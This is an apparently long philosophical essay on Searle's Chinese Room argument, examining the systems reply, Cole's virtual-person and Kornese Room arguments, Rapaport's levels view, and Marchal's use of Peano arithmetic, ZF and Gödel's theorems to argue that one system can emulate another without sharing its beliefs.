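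Boden criticizes Searle's reply to people who wanted to put the computer in a robot with a television camera for eyes and motors to move its limbs. Searle imagines himself inside the robot, where he receives symbols from the camera and sends out symbols that move the arms, without knowing where the symbols come from or what they do. He doesn't see what is in front of the robot or intend to move its arm, so he concludes that adding a body makes no difference. *Boden's Reply*, a set of teaching notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains Boden's point that Searle-in-the-robot has the job of a brain. Computational psychologists hold that a person sees apples or understands English by means of a brain, not that the brain itself does. It would therefore be no surprise if the robot's "brain" failed to understand what the robot was saying.

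Dennett had made a similar point about himself, saying that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as a man insisting that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. In a letter in The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Dennett replied that Searle had chosen his verb well, since a stomach can digest a pizza. He asked whether a stomach can also eat one, and which part of Searle enjoys it.

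The answer depends on whether "understand" works more like "digest" or like "enjoy". Dennett has the stronger case for "enjoy", since we would normally ask whether a woman understood the lecture, and only a neuroscientist would ask whether her temporal lobe did. But the way we use the verb doesn't settle much. Even if some things are true only of whole persons, someone still has to show that the robot, or the room, is a whole person. The teaching notes add that Searle's reply treats the brain as the person, which is a controversial view. But it is not a foolish one, since many people believe that if surgeons moved Einstein's brain into another body, Einstein would go with it.

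The charge also doesn't quite fit the operator. If Boden is right, a brain is the wrong sort of thing to understand English, but the operator is a human being, who can understand a language. "The man in the robot doesn't understand Chinese" therefore makes sense, and it is true. The mistake must lie in Searle's next step, from the man to the robot, and in objecting to that step Boden is rejecting the ownership premise. Her more useful observation may be that the man is conscious and a computer's processor isn't. No one would think to ask what it is like to be a processor, but Searle gives its job to somebody with a point of view, so we naturally take up that point of view.

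### Neurons that know what they are doing

If the ownership premise is supposed to be a general truth about processes and minds, we can test it on a case where we already know the answer. In *Thought and thought experiments* (1984), the philosopher David Cole supposes that each of his neurons is conscious. It notices its neighbours dousing it with neurotransmitters, feels itself fire, and squirts neurotransmitters at other neurons. None of the neurons understands English. Cole thinks that if someone told them their activity adds up to a man who does, they would find the idea implausible, even though it is true. If each neuron thought in Chinese, Cole would still understand English and no Chinese.

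We can apply Searle's argument to the neurons. They carry out the process, and none of them understands English. If any understanding the process produced had to belong to whatever carried it out, the process would produce no understanding of English, and Cole would not understand the language he wrote his paper in. Since he does, the ownership premise is false of neurons. Real neurons presumably aren't conscious, but that doesn't affect the argument. Cole makes them conscious only so that they can have opinions, as the operator does, and he concludes that the opinions of those who carry out a process don't reliably indicate what it produces.

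A defender of Searle could restrict the ownership premise to operators who carry out every step, since each neuron does only a tiny part of the work while the operator does all of it. The restricted premise would be enough for Searle's purposes, because a single run without understanding would refute computationalism, but it needs a justification. In "The Game", a story that Anatoly Mickevich published in 1961 under the name Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and do simple sums on binary numbers, passing the results to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. None of them understood the Portuguese, but the restricted premise doesn't apply because no student did all the work, so it remains open whether anyone else understood it. It is hard to see why having one student do all the work would settle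 the question. Searle's best attempt at a reason is to have the operator memorise the rules, so that the whole system is inside him.

A defender could also say that neurons, unlike paper, have the causal powers to produce understanding. This is Searle's considered view, and Cole's case doesn't refute it. But then the argument depends on what the system is made of, as with Haugeland's demon.

Cole's case cannot make it any likelier that somebody in the room understands Chinese. We are confident that Cole understands English because he is a human being who speaks it, and we would be confident even if we had never heard of neurons. We have no such independent knowledge about the room.

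### Begging the question

Searle's main complaint about the systems reply is that its defenders simply insist that the system understands. As far as he can tell, their only ground is that the room's answers would fool native speakers, but whether that is good enough evidence of understanding is part of the dispute. His example is meant to show that two systems could both pass the Turing test although only one understands, so repeating that both pass does not answer him.

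He supports this by imagining that the man has memorised the rules and comparing his English with his Chinese. The part of the man that handles English knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Searle concludes that the two parts are not even remotely alike.

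This criticism seems fair against people who offer the systems reply as a proof. The man is part of a larger system, but so is a car's driver, and that doesn't show that the larger system understands anything. The philosopher Michael Shaffer, who defends a version of the reply based on what is possible, agrees that the familiar versions beg the question. But somebody who only denies the ownership premise isn't claiming that the system understands, so they don't beg the question. Searle claims to have shown that there is no understanding, so he has to rule out every subject that might have it.

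Searle's comparison credits the Chinese part of the man with only what the operator knows about Chinese, which is the rule about squiggles and squoggles. If the program produced a Chinese speaker, she would presumably know about restaurants and hamburgers, and might know nothing about the rules, just as most English speakers know nothing about their neurons. The philosopher Tim Crane agrees with Searle that thinking can't be just symbol manipulation, but says that Searle's argument also begs the question, because it in effect denies the central thesis of AI.

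### A stomach with a mind

Searle also argues that the systems reply has absurd consequences. At some level of description, a stomach processes information. It transforms input into output in a regular way and runs any number of programs in doing so. If input, output and a program in between are enough for understanding, he says, then stomachs, hearts and livers understand things too. He rejects the objection that the room processes information while the stomach processes food, because the Chinese symbols carry no information for the man in the room. They mean something only to the people outside, who could also interpret the contents of his stomach as information.

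The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Searle replies that a science of the mind has to explain what distinguishes people from thermostats, which it can't do if minds are everywhere or if observers decide which things have them.

According to the reflections in *The Mind's I*, we don't have to see minds everywhere. We can find a Chopin concerto in the bubbles of a fizzy drink, or the history of the United States in the holes of a Swiss cheese, but only by making up a code afterwards to fit. A mind needs a system of representations that keeps itself up to date, and no code that stays fixed over time will reveal such a system in a liver.

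Suppose a man claims that his stomach answers questions about physics. He records its movements after lunch and writes a code that turns them into a good explanation of why light bends near the sun. We then ask about the orbit of Mercury and require him to use the same code. The stomach churns much as before, and the code produces gibberish. He can write a new code that gives the right answer, but only if he already knows the answer, so the knowledge of physics comes from him and not his stomach. By contrast, whoever wrote the book of Einstein's brain fixed the rule for turning the mouth neurons' activity into words before anyone asked a question, and the same rule works for the next question too.

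This handles the stomach example fairly well, but it doesn't fully meet Searle's demand for a distinction that doesn't depend on an observer, because somebody would still have to decide which fixed codes count and how good the answers must be. Computationalists have to solve that problem, since they need an account of what running a program is, but the level-confusion objection doesn't depend on a solution. A critic who says that the man's ignorance proves nothing about the room hasn't given any reason to think that the room has a mind, or that a stomach does.

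### Bits of paper

In dismissing the systems reply, Searle found it hard to believe that, while a person doesn't understand Chinese, "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" might. He and Dennett later fought over this phrase. The first printing of *The Mind's I* misquoted "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper" five times in its reflections, and called the remark an offhand comment that had blinded Searle to the realities of the situation.

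In his review Searle accused the editors of fabricating the quotation and basing their argument on it. He said the quotation was the opposite of what he meant, since his own statement of the systems reply made clear that the program would fill a very large number of pieces of paper. In his letter Dennett apologised for the error, which he called inadvertent, but denied that it mattered. He said that after correcting the phrase, the editors didn't need to change another word or comma.

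Dennett then suggested describing the system as a person plus the Library of Congress and its staff, since a person plus bits of paper doesn't sound very different from a person alone. Searle had written to him that the size of the program makes no difference, because no amount of paper adds to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that nobody had said it did; the claim was that the whole system has powers the man lacks.

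The quarrel over the wording is petty, but it shows how much the description affects what people are willing to believe. The reflections point out that Searle begins with Schank's program, which could answer limited questions about a few subjects, and then asks us to imagine one that passes the Turing test, without saying how much bigger it would have to be. Working through even the existing programs by hand would have taken days, if not weeks or months, and the reflections suggest that the larger one would run to millions or billions of pages. A reader who pictures a man with a rulebook on his lap underestimates the scale of the task, as does one who pictures Einstein's operator with a notepad.

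The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle's argument to that of a man who waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. Waving a magnet is the right sort of process, but his arm moves far too slowly to produce visible light. The comparison explains how a process can seem to fail at one scale and work at another. But nobody can calculate how many pages it takes to make a mind, the way physicists can calculate how fast the magnet would have to move. The Churchlands themselves don't believe the Chinese Room understands Chinese, because they think it runs the wrong kind of program.

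Imagining a bigger system affects people's intuitions differently. The physicist Roger Penrose imagines the population of India doing the calculations, and finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding would accompany their work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil imagines a hundred trillion people and asks who is to say that they don't form a conscious system. The logician Jack Copeland thinks a crowd only makes it more obvious that arguing from the parts to the whole is a fallacy. Searle is right that size alone won't produce a mind, since hurricanes are enormous and understand nothing. But the scale of such systems undermines any confidence that we could tell, by imagining the room, that there is no mind there.

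At one point the reflections give too much weight to scale, too, crediting the written symbols with almost all of the understanding and the demon with hardly any. But a stack of paper in an empty room isn't thinking about anything. If the level-confusion objection is right that we shouldn't assign the understanding to the man, we shouldn't assign it to the paper either. A defender of the systems reply should say that the understanding belongs to the whole system while it runs.

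### What is left of the argument

In his answer to Dennett's letter, Searle denied that he had ever argued that the system understands nothing because its parts understand nothing. He could hardly accept such an argument, since he thinks that understanding is a feature of the brain at a higher level than the individual neuron, much as water is liquid although no molecule is. He called the distinction between the levels "quite valid" but irrelevant. In his view the whole system, even one as big as the Library of Congress, has no more means than the man of attaching any meaning to the symbols. (In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett complained that this was the last time for years that Searle had addressed any of his specific criticisms.)

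The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's case as resting on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shapes) is not enough for semantics (meaning). If Searle can establish the claim about syntax without the room, he doesn't need the ownership premise, and the room is only an illustration. If he uses the room to establish it, his evidence is that the man handles the symbols and finds no meaning in them. He then needs the ownership premise again to conclude that the symbols have no meaning for anyone.

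The level-confusion objection therefore defeats the Chinese Room as a proof. In 2010 Searle still wrote that the room had demonstrated that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality (the "aboutness" of mental states), but a demonstration can't depend on a premise that Cole's neurons and Haugeland's demon both contradict. The objection doesn't show that his conclusion is false, because the whole system may still not understand Chinese, even though the man's failure to understand it doesn't prove that.

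Some of Searle's critics claim more than this. Haugeland calls the operator a mere implementer whose ignorance is irrelevant, and the objection supports that claim. But he adds that the implemented mind would understand, which assumes that there is one. Marchal makes the same assumption about his emulated Chinese speaker. Copeland is more careful and says only that the players' failure to understand Chinese doesn't entail that the simulation as a whole doesn't understand it.

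## Can one system emulate another without sharing its beliefs?

Marchal's remark about solving Einstein's equation comes at the end of an argument about two mathematical theories. One theory can reproduce the other's proof of a statement that it cannot prove on its own. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett had called the heart of the systems reply a distinction between levels that is neither mysterious nor new. Marchal makes that distinction in a mathematical argument whose steps a patient reader can check.

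### Two theorem provers

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the whole numbers. It has a few axioms about counting, adding and multiplying, plus the axioms of induction. Induction means that if 0 has a property, and the next number after any number with the property has it too, then every number has it. ZF, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, is a much stronger theory about sets. PA's sentences can be translated into sentences about sets so that ZF proves the translation of everything PA proves. ZF also proves the translations of some sentences that PA doesn't prove.

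We can turn either theory into a machine by programming a computer to start from the axioms, apply the rules of logic in every possible way, and print each theorem it derives. Marchal calls such machines believers. In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004), he stipulates that a machine believes a proposition if and only if it asserts it, and he admits that this is a naive way to talk. These beliefs can be false, as when a machine asserts that London is the capital of France. A theorem prover asserts a proposition by proving it, so "PA believes that 7 is prime" means only that PA proves that 7 is prime.

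### A proof that PA can check but not use

A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. ZF proves that PA is consistent. Roughly, the proof collects all the whole numbers into one set, shows that PA's axioms are true of them, and shows that the rules of logic never lead from truths to a falsehood. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA never proves it.

This proof is long but finite. Each line is either an axiom of ZF or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so checking it is mechanical. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to do this kind of checking with arithmetic. If we give every symbol a number, we can code each line, and then the whole proof, as a single number. "This line follows from those two" then becomes a statement about how the lines' numbers are related, which we can verify by calculating. PA can do any calculation of this kind, so PA proves that ZF proves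 that PA is consistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. The proof uses a sentence about numbers, G, which Gödel constructed so that PA proves G is equivalent to "PA does not prove G".

1. Suppose PA proved G. PA could check that proof, so it would also prove "PA proves G". But G is equivalent to the denial of that, so PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.
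2. PA can reproduce the reasoning in step 1. So PA proves "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G", and therefore "if PA is consistent, then G".
3. If PA also proved that it is consistent, it would prove G, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

Most of the work is in step 2. According to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, one part of that step takes about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering.

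### The same steps in symbols

Let Prov(T, A) be the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "theory T proves A". Let Con(T) express "T is consistent", which is short for ¬Prov(T, 0 = 1), where ¬ means "not". The sign ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". If PA is consistent, then:

1. ZF ⊢ Con(PA)
2. PA ⊢ Prov(ZF, Con(PA))
3. PA ⊬ Con(PA)
4. PA ⊬ Prov(ZF, Con(PA)) → Con(PA)

Line 2 holds because PA can check the proof mentioned in line 1, and line 3 is Gödel's theorem. Line 4 follows from those two, because if PA proved the conditional, it could combine it with line 2 to get Con(PA), which line 3 rules out. So PA cannot prove the step from "ZF proves Con(PA)" to "Con(PA) is true".

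A theory can even reproduce ZF's proof and contradict its conclusion. One example is PA with ¬Con(PA) added as an axiom. If PA is consistent, it can't prove Con(PA), so adding the denial doesn't create a contradiction. The new theory contains all of PA, so it still proves that ZF proves PA consistent, but one of its axioms is that PA is inconsistent. We would call this theory wrong about the natural numbers, but that judgment relies on more than PA can prove.

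A proof of PA's consistency in a stronger theory such as ZF would hardly reassure a sceptic, a point the textbook sets as an exercise. Anyone who doubts PA has at least as much reason to doubt ZF, which includes it. We could add Con(PA) to PA as an axiom, but the result would be a different theory that couldn't prove its own consistency either.

### No universal prover

Marchal concludes that one machine can emulate another without sharing its beliefs. Universal machines can all emulate one another equally well if we ignore time and memory, but they don't all prove the same things when used as theorem provers. In *Attempt toward a systematic description*, Marchal (2007) writes that there is no universal notion of provability, and that there are as many notions as there are machines, humans included.

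There are universal computers, but there can be no universal prover. Suppose a theory proved only truths and settled, for every program, whether it ever stops. We could then find out whether any given program stops by searching through the theory's proofs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can do this for every program, so there is no such theory. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is more general. If a list of axioms can be generated mechanically, is consistent, and includes some very basic arithmetic, it leaves some sentence of arithmetic neither proved nor disproved. *High School Algebra and the Limits of AI* (2026), published by the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA), gives a plain account of the theorem and warns against reading it as a general limit on what anyone can know. The limit applies to each formal system separately.

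PA and ZF differ much less in what they can compute than in what they can prove. An online post, *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, notes that someone who knew all the logical implications of PA would also know those of ZFC, which is ZF with one more axiom. To find out whether ZFC proves a sentence, they could look up whether PA proves "ZFC proves this sentence" (assuming PA proves no false sentences of that kind). For every theorem of ZFC, PA proves that ZFC proves it, but PA doesn't prove all of those theorems itself.

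### Adding in either order

Marchal's second example uses a weaker emulator, and what it lacks is easier to see. Baez (2011), in *Weak Systems of Arithmetic*, describes Robinson arithmetic, or Q. It keeps PA's rules for addition and multiplication and has an axiom that every number except zero comes directly after another number, but it has no induction. Marchal uses a slightly smaller version, which he notes is still as powerful as a universal machine, so it can emulate PA.

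Q has two rules for addition. The first is that x + 0 = x. The second is that x plus the number after y is the number after x + y. Q can prove that 2 + 1 = 1 + 2 by using these rules to show that both sides equal 3, and it can do the same for any other specific pair of numbers. But it can't prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y.

The reason is that Q's axioms also fit a strange number system. Take the ordinary numbers and add two extra objects, *a* and *b*, each coming directly after itself. Let anything plus *a* be *b*, and anything plus *b* be *a*. Both rules for addition still hold, and we can define multiplication to fit as well. But *a* + *b* = *a*, while *b* + *a* = *b*. The axioms are true in this system and the general law is false, so the law can't follow from the axioms.

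PA proves the law by induction. Q can check that proof, so Q proves that PA proves the law, but it doesn't prove the law itself. In Marchal's words, the weaker theory "has no opinion on the induction axioms" that PA uses. This example doesn't need Gödel's second theorem, whose usual proof doesn't work in Q, according to the textbook.

The example also refutes an arithmetical counterpart of the ownership premise, that the theorems of an emulated theory must be theorems of the emulator. If that were true, Q would prove the general law, and it doesn't. Marchal says that Searle would here be confusing Robinson arithmetic with PA, or with Bruno. The emulated theory need not be better than the emulator. If we add 0 = 1 to PA as an axiom, PA proves that the resulting theory proves 0 = 1. If PA had to prove every theorem of each theory it can emulate, it would be inconsistent. But an emulator can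 also share all the beliefs of the system it emulates. ZF, for example, can emulate PA and proves everything PA proves.

### Disbelieving and not understanding

All of this concerns what a system accepts, but the problem for the man in the Chinese Room is that he has no idea what the Chinese replies are about, not that he doubts them.

The mathematician Edward Nelson shows that not trusting a principle is different from not understanding it. In *Outline*, he rejects induction as a general principle because he thinks its only justification is an appeal to the whole numbers as a completed infinity. He could go through a proof by induction line by line and agree that PA proves its conclusion, without accepting the conclusion himself. As far as belief goes, he was in much the same position as Q, but he understood induction perfectly well. Marchal treats a lack of trust and a lack of understanding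 as much the same thing when he writes that PA has no reason to trust or even understand ZF.

Con(PA) is a sentence in PA's own language, so other theorems of ZF make a better parallel with the room. ZF proves that some infinite sets are too big for their members to be listed, even in an endless list. PA's language is about whole numbers only, so it has no sentence about such sets. PA can still prove that ZF proves the theorem, by working with the sentence's code number, much as the man works with the shapes of Chinese characters.

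Even with this better example, Searle could say that PA doesn't understand "7 is prime" either, and that ZF understands nothing about sets. Both systems derive strings of symbols from other strings, and he says that isn't enough for understanding. Searle (2002) contrasts strong AI with "Weak AI", the view that a computer can simulate mental processes. PA's ability to emulate ZF doesn't count against accepting weak AI and rejecting strong AI.

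Marchal agrees with Searle that simulating a Chinese speaker is different from speaking Chinese. He distinguishes the simulator from the simulated speaker, and PA and ZF illustrate this distinction. But we already know that PA and ZF are two theories, and ZF proves that PA is consistent whether or not anyone emulates ZF. In the Chinese Room, people disagree about whether there is a second party.

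This doesn't trouble Marchal, because he assumes computationalism. In the 2004 paper he says he is working out its consequences, not arguing for or against it. He also assumes that arithmetical truths hold independently of people and the physical universe, and he concludes that experiences belong to types of computation, not to a machine's physical activity. On that view, an emulated speaker doesn't depend on the man in the room in the way most people would suppose. The claims in the abstract of Marchal (2015), a peer-reviewed paper, also rest on computationalism. Searle rejects computationalism, and the theorems about PA and ZF give him no reason to accept it.

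### Proving and knowing

Marchal doesn't treat proof as knowledge, and he explains the difference with a puzzle from the logician Raymond Smullyan. On an island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells a visitor, "You will never know that I am a knight." If the native is a knave, his statement is false, so the visitor will know that he is a knight. But nobody can know something false, so he must be a knight. A visitor who works this out then knows that the native is a knight, which paradoxically means that a knight has made a false statement.

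Now suppose the native says, "You will never *believe* that I am a knight." If the visitor comes to believe it, the statement is false and the native is a knave, so the visitor is mistaken. If the visitor never believes it, the statement is true and the native is a knight. There is no paradox this time, because beliefs can be false. But a visitor whose beliefs are all true can never believe that the native is a knight, even though he is. Similarly, PA cannot prove G if it is consistent.

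Provability therefore behaves like belief. Knowing something guarantees that it is true, but a theory can't in general prove that whatever it proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves "if PA proves A, then A" only for those sentences A that it proves anyway. This means that, in Marchal's argument, PA can't always go from "PA proves A" to A, any more than it can from "ZF proves A". So the missing step in line 4 doesn't in itself show that PA is handling another theory's reasoning. To separate the two theories, it is enough that ZF proves a sentence that PA doesn't. The example of adding in either order shows this more simply.

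Marchal defines knowledge as true belief, a definition that Plato discusses in the *Theaetetus*. Most philosophers think this is too weak, since it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. Marchal also doesn't think that a list of theorems captures everything we might mean by belief. In a later post, Marchal (2017) writes that personal conviction is always beyond language, and that nobody can communicate or justify it. If he is right, we learn little about conviction by comparing what PA and ZF prove, and it is hard to see how we could learn more about understanding that way.

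### From theorems to neurons

The book of Einstein's brain is much less tidy than ZF. Jesse Mazer pointed out this difference in Peck's *Penrose and algorithms* (2007), a thread on the Everything List about whether Gödel's theorems show that human reasoning is not mechanical.

In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz sets out the philosopher John Lucas's 1961 version of that argument. Suppose my mind is equivalent to a machine. Then the mathematical sentences I accept, with everything that follows from them, form a theory that includes PA. By Gödel's first theorem, there is a true sentence that this theory doesn't prove. But I can see that the sentence is true, so the theory must include it, which is a contradiction. The weak point is the claim that I can see the sentence is true, because I would have to know that everything I accept is consistent.

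A mathematician can judge whether each axiom of PA is true. Mazer objects that the axioms for a simulated brain would instead describe its starting state and how its cells behave, so nobody could inspect them and be sure that the brain would never make a mistake in arithmetic.

The same difference weakens the comparison between ZF and an emulated Einstein. A theory based on the book would prove sentences such as "the neuron on page 12 fires at step 900" and, eventually, sentences about which words come out, but it would have no sentences about space or light. So to find out what an emulated Einstein believes, we have to interpret the words, as we do with anyone else, rather than list what the book's theory proves.

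Another participant in Peck's thread replied that for any machine that does mathematics there is an equivalent system of mathematical axioms. If we tried something similar with Einstein by taking everything he asserted about physics as an axiom, the resulting theory would be inconsistent, because he added a cosmological constant to his equations in 1917 and gave it up in the early 1930s. In standard logic, every sentence follows from an inconsistent theory. Marchal's machines believe whatever follows from their beliefs, so by that standard Einstein would have believed everything. A fixed list of axioms can't represent the fact that he changed his mind.

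The operator can still emulate Einstein without agreeing with him. He can verify that the book's rules lead to a sentence about the bending of light, but if he can read the sentence, he still has to decide whether to believe it. Unlike PA, he can consider how often Einstein was right about such things, or test the claim during a solar eclipse.

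## If the emulator is not the one answering, what is?

An operator who can check a reply step by step and still disagree with it is probably not its author. The other candidates are the book, the computer (if a computer does the work), the whole system of operator and book, and a virtual person. David Cole uses "virtual person" to mean someone who exists because a program is running but is neither the program nor the machine running it. Most arguments about these candidates concern only who gives the answers, on the assumption that somebody does.

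The operator has some claim to be the one answering, because he writes every mark, no reply would come out without him, and he is the only party in the room whom everybody agrees to be conscious. But the answers have nothing to do with his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Cole's point with ordinary conversational questions, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The operator may be a tall man who skipped breakfast, and the reply may still describe a short woman who had noodles, because it comes from the program and its database. The only thing about him that matters is how hard he works, which affects how long the questioner has to wait.

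These questions test where the answers come from, not whether they are true. An emulated Einstein without a body would be wrong about his height, whoever he was. Even if an answer isn't the operator's, it may not be anyone else's either. A man who reads "Call me Ishmael" aloud from *Moby-Dick* isn't giving his own name or that of any real person, because Ishmael is a fictional character.

### The book on the shelf

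The argument that the book gives the answers is that it contains everything specific to Einstein. If the operator switched to a book of Niels Bohr's brain, he would produce Bohr's opinions, and if someone else operated Einstein's book, the opinions would still be Einstein's.

Cole objects that a program does nothing until it runs. The computer scientist William Rapaport agrees in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, his comments on Cole for a 1990 philosophy conference. He borrows a comparison from a textbook by Andrew Tanenbaum, in which a process, meaning a program in execution, is like a live animal, while the program by itself is like a dead animal or a model of one.

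Counting also poses a problem. Two operators could work from two copies of the book at the same time, one answering questions about sailing and the other about Einstein's sister. The two conversations would soon produce separate sets of memories, and the original text would contain neither.

If nobody has ever opened the book, it seems better to call it a record of a man who could think than a subject. People can understand and believe things without anything going through their minds. A woman in dreamless sleep, for example, still understands German and still believes that light bends near the sun, and someone might say the same of the closed book. But we credit the sleeper with German because she has used it before and will use it again when she wakes. No one has yet understood anything by means of the unopened book.

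It is harder to say what happens to the emulated Einstein, if there is one, when the operator stops for lunch halfway through a sentence. The pages keep every charge as the operator left it, so when he returns, the emulated Einstein will finish the sentence without noticing a gap. Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient until their instruments detect no electrical activity in her brain, and she can wake with her memories intact. We say that she existed throughout, but her body was there the whole time, and the emulated Einstein has only the pages. Nobody is thinking while the operator is away, but it is less clear whether somebody exists who could be thinking. The answer would matter if someone proposed burning the book before the operator returned.

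### An old woman and a young man

Cole's main argument against the operator being the one who answers appeared in "Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity" (1991). He imagines a "Kornese Room" in which one operator runs a large program that can converse in Chinese and Korean. The program uses one database for questions in Chinese and another for questions in Korean, and no information passes between the two. The answers in Chinese are those of an elderly woman, and the answers in Korean are those of a young man. They have different memories, opinions and personalities, and each denies knowing the other's language.

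Call the woman W, the man M and the operator O, and let "=" stand for numerical identity. Rapaport sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. W ≠ M.
2. W = O if and only if M = O.
3. So either W and M are both O, or neither of them is.
4. They can't both be O, because then W = M, which contradicts step 1.
5. So W ≠ O and M ≠ O.

Step 4 uses the transitivity of identity: if two things are each identical with a third, they are identical with each other. Step 2 is based on the fact that the operator does exactly the same kind of work for both answerers. Anyone who claimed that he is the woman but not the man would have to find a difference in how he handles the two databases, and there isn't one.

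The argument also covers Searle's original room, which has only one answerer. Suppose we add a Korean database to that room, in a separate cupboard. The new database has no effect on the Chinese conversation, so it can hardly change who is speaking Chinese. If the operator isn't the Chinese speaker after we add it, he wasn't the Chinese speaker before. The same goes for an operator who alternates between Einstein's book and Bohr's, a page at a time. If he were both the emulated Einstein and the emulated Bohr, the two would be one person, even though they disagree about quantum mechanics.

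Cole's second argument needs only one database. The operator could lose his job and a replacement could carry on from the same page without the questioner outside noticing. If a single mind takes part in the whole conversation, it can't be the first operator's, because the answers continue after he leaves. Emulating Einstein by hand would require many thousands of replacement operators to produce a single word.

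A computer can take the operator's place in both arguments. One computer could run both databases, and a technician could move a conversation to another computer partway through. Cole therefore concludes that Searle was right that no computer will ever understand a language. He thinks Searle was wrong to infer that there can be no artificial minds, because the persons whom computers realise may understand what the computers don't.

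### One processor inside another

Cole draws an analogy with software that makes a computer with an Intel 8088 processor behave like one with a Z80. The emulated Z80 is a virtual machine, like the games console on the laptop, and a virtual person would depend on a computer in the same way. She would exist solely because of the computer's activity, but she would not be the computer, and she would understand Chinese.

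Cole thinks that human minds and persons are likewise distinct from the brains that realise them, so a virtual person is no stranger in this respect than an ordinary one.

Marvin Minsky suggested a similar reply when Searle's article came out in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. The philosopher Tim Maudlin took it up in 1989 in a paper mainly about whether a computer made of water buckets could be conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities". In 1996, David Chalmers said the Chinese Room might be "two mental systems realized within the same physical space".

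Chalmers's version explains more clearly what would keep the two minds separate. The operator carries out every step of the Chinese speaker's thinking, but each mind depends on a different causal organisation. The connections among the operator's neurons explain why he is bored, while those among the symbols explain why the Chinese speaker is annoyed by a question. What one of them feels doesn't alter the other's mood or replies. On this account, the operator is only a causal facilitator, and what he is conscious of has no bearing on what she is conscious of.

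The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle's argument, dismisses such replies as heroic resorts to metaphysics. The charge seems unfair to the claim that there are two organisations, since an emulated Z80 also has its own organisation. It is fairer against the further claim that the second organisation has experiences, because Chalmers needs a theory of consciousness to support that.

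### Is someone with a calculator adding?

Rapaport is sympathetic to Cole and thinks something in the room does understand Chinese, but he wants to credit the operator with understanding too. He calls Cole's argument valid but unsound, or perhaps badly expressed, because it uses identity ("=") to relate the operator to the woman and the man. The operator implements them both, and implementing someone is different from being identical with them.

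This doesn't make any of the five steps false. If the operator merely implements both answerers, he is neither of them, which is what Cole set out to prove. The two disagree over whether the operator can understand Chinese without being the person who speaks it.

Rapaport thinks the operator can understand Chinese without knowing it, and he gives examples of people who do other things without knowing it. A student computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers by following a list of instructions, although nobody has told her what a greatest common divisor is. Someone presses the buttons on a calculator and obtains a statistic he has never heard of. Rapaport says this person is computing the statistic, though indirectly, and could truthfully add that he has no idea how to compute it. In the same way, the operator has two unrelated ways of understanding language. One is how he understands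 English, and the other is following the rules for Chinese.

Rapaport makes a further argument from computer programs. His research group built CASSIE, a program meant to model someone who understands language. It was written in a special-purpose system, which was itself written in Lisp. On one of the group's machines, another program translated the Lisp into C and then into the machine's own instructions. If a Lisp program computes greatest common divisors, so does the C program translated from it, since we could take the C program away and use it without knowing where it came from. Rapaport concludes that if CASSIE understands anything, so does every level below it, down to the physical machine.

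That seems right for computing but doubtful for understanding. A tourist who points her phone at a Hungarian menu and reads the translation has, in a sense, translated the menu, but it doesn't follow that she understands Hungarian, even indirectly. We use "compute" and "translate" for whoever gets the job done, by any means, but "understand" for someone who can use what they understand. The operator can't use his supposed Chinese to order lunch or recognise an insult.

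Another of Rapaport's examples has the same weakness. A Korean scholar lectures eloquently on some plays without knowing that they are translations of Shakespeare, so he understands Shakespeare but doesn't understand that he does. But the scholar can explain why Hamlet hesitates. He lacks only the author's name, whereas the operator doesn't know what any of his sentences are about.

If all mental states passed down from level to level, the operator with two books would hold both the emulated Einstein's beliefs about quantum mechanics and the emulated Bohr's, which contradict each other. Rapaport can avoid the contradiction by comparing the operator to a man using two calculators, each giving its own result. But then it is simpler to say that there are two sets of beliefs and neither is the operator's. Rapaport comes close to this when he says that the operator understands only "indirectly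 and ignorantly". At the end he wonders whether we should say merely that adding is going on, and asks where the "I" comes from.

In a letter to Cole that month, he revised the claim in his written comments that a process understands Chinese. He now thought that understanding *is* a process, and that the machine, virtual or physical, is what understands. This is an improvement, for the same reason that we say a runner runs and not that a race does. It also moves him closer to Cole, because it allows that a virtual machine may be what understands.

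### A smaller system

The whole system looks like a safe candidate, because if what understanding requires is anywhere in the room, the whole room has it. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett wrote that it is an error to deny that a system understands Chinese because none of its parts does. He described this as the same error, in reverse, as looking for the part of Searle that enjoys the pizza.

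But Cole's argument applies to the system too. There is one room and there are two answerers, so neither answerer can be the room.

A defender of the systems reply could answer that there are two systems, which overlap because they share an operator, as two firms might share an accountant. On Rapaport's account, a process consists of a program together with a running record of its current step and values. Since no information passes between the Chinese and Korean databases, we can divide both the program and the record in two. The two systems are then the operator working on the Chinese part and the operator working on the Korean part.

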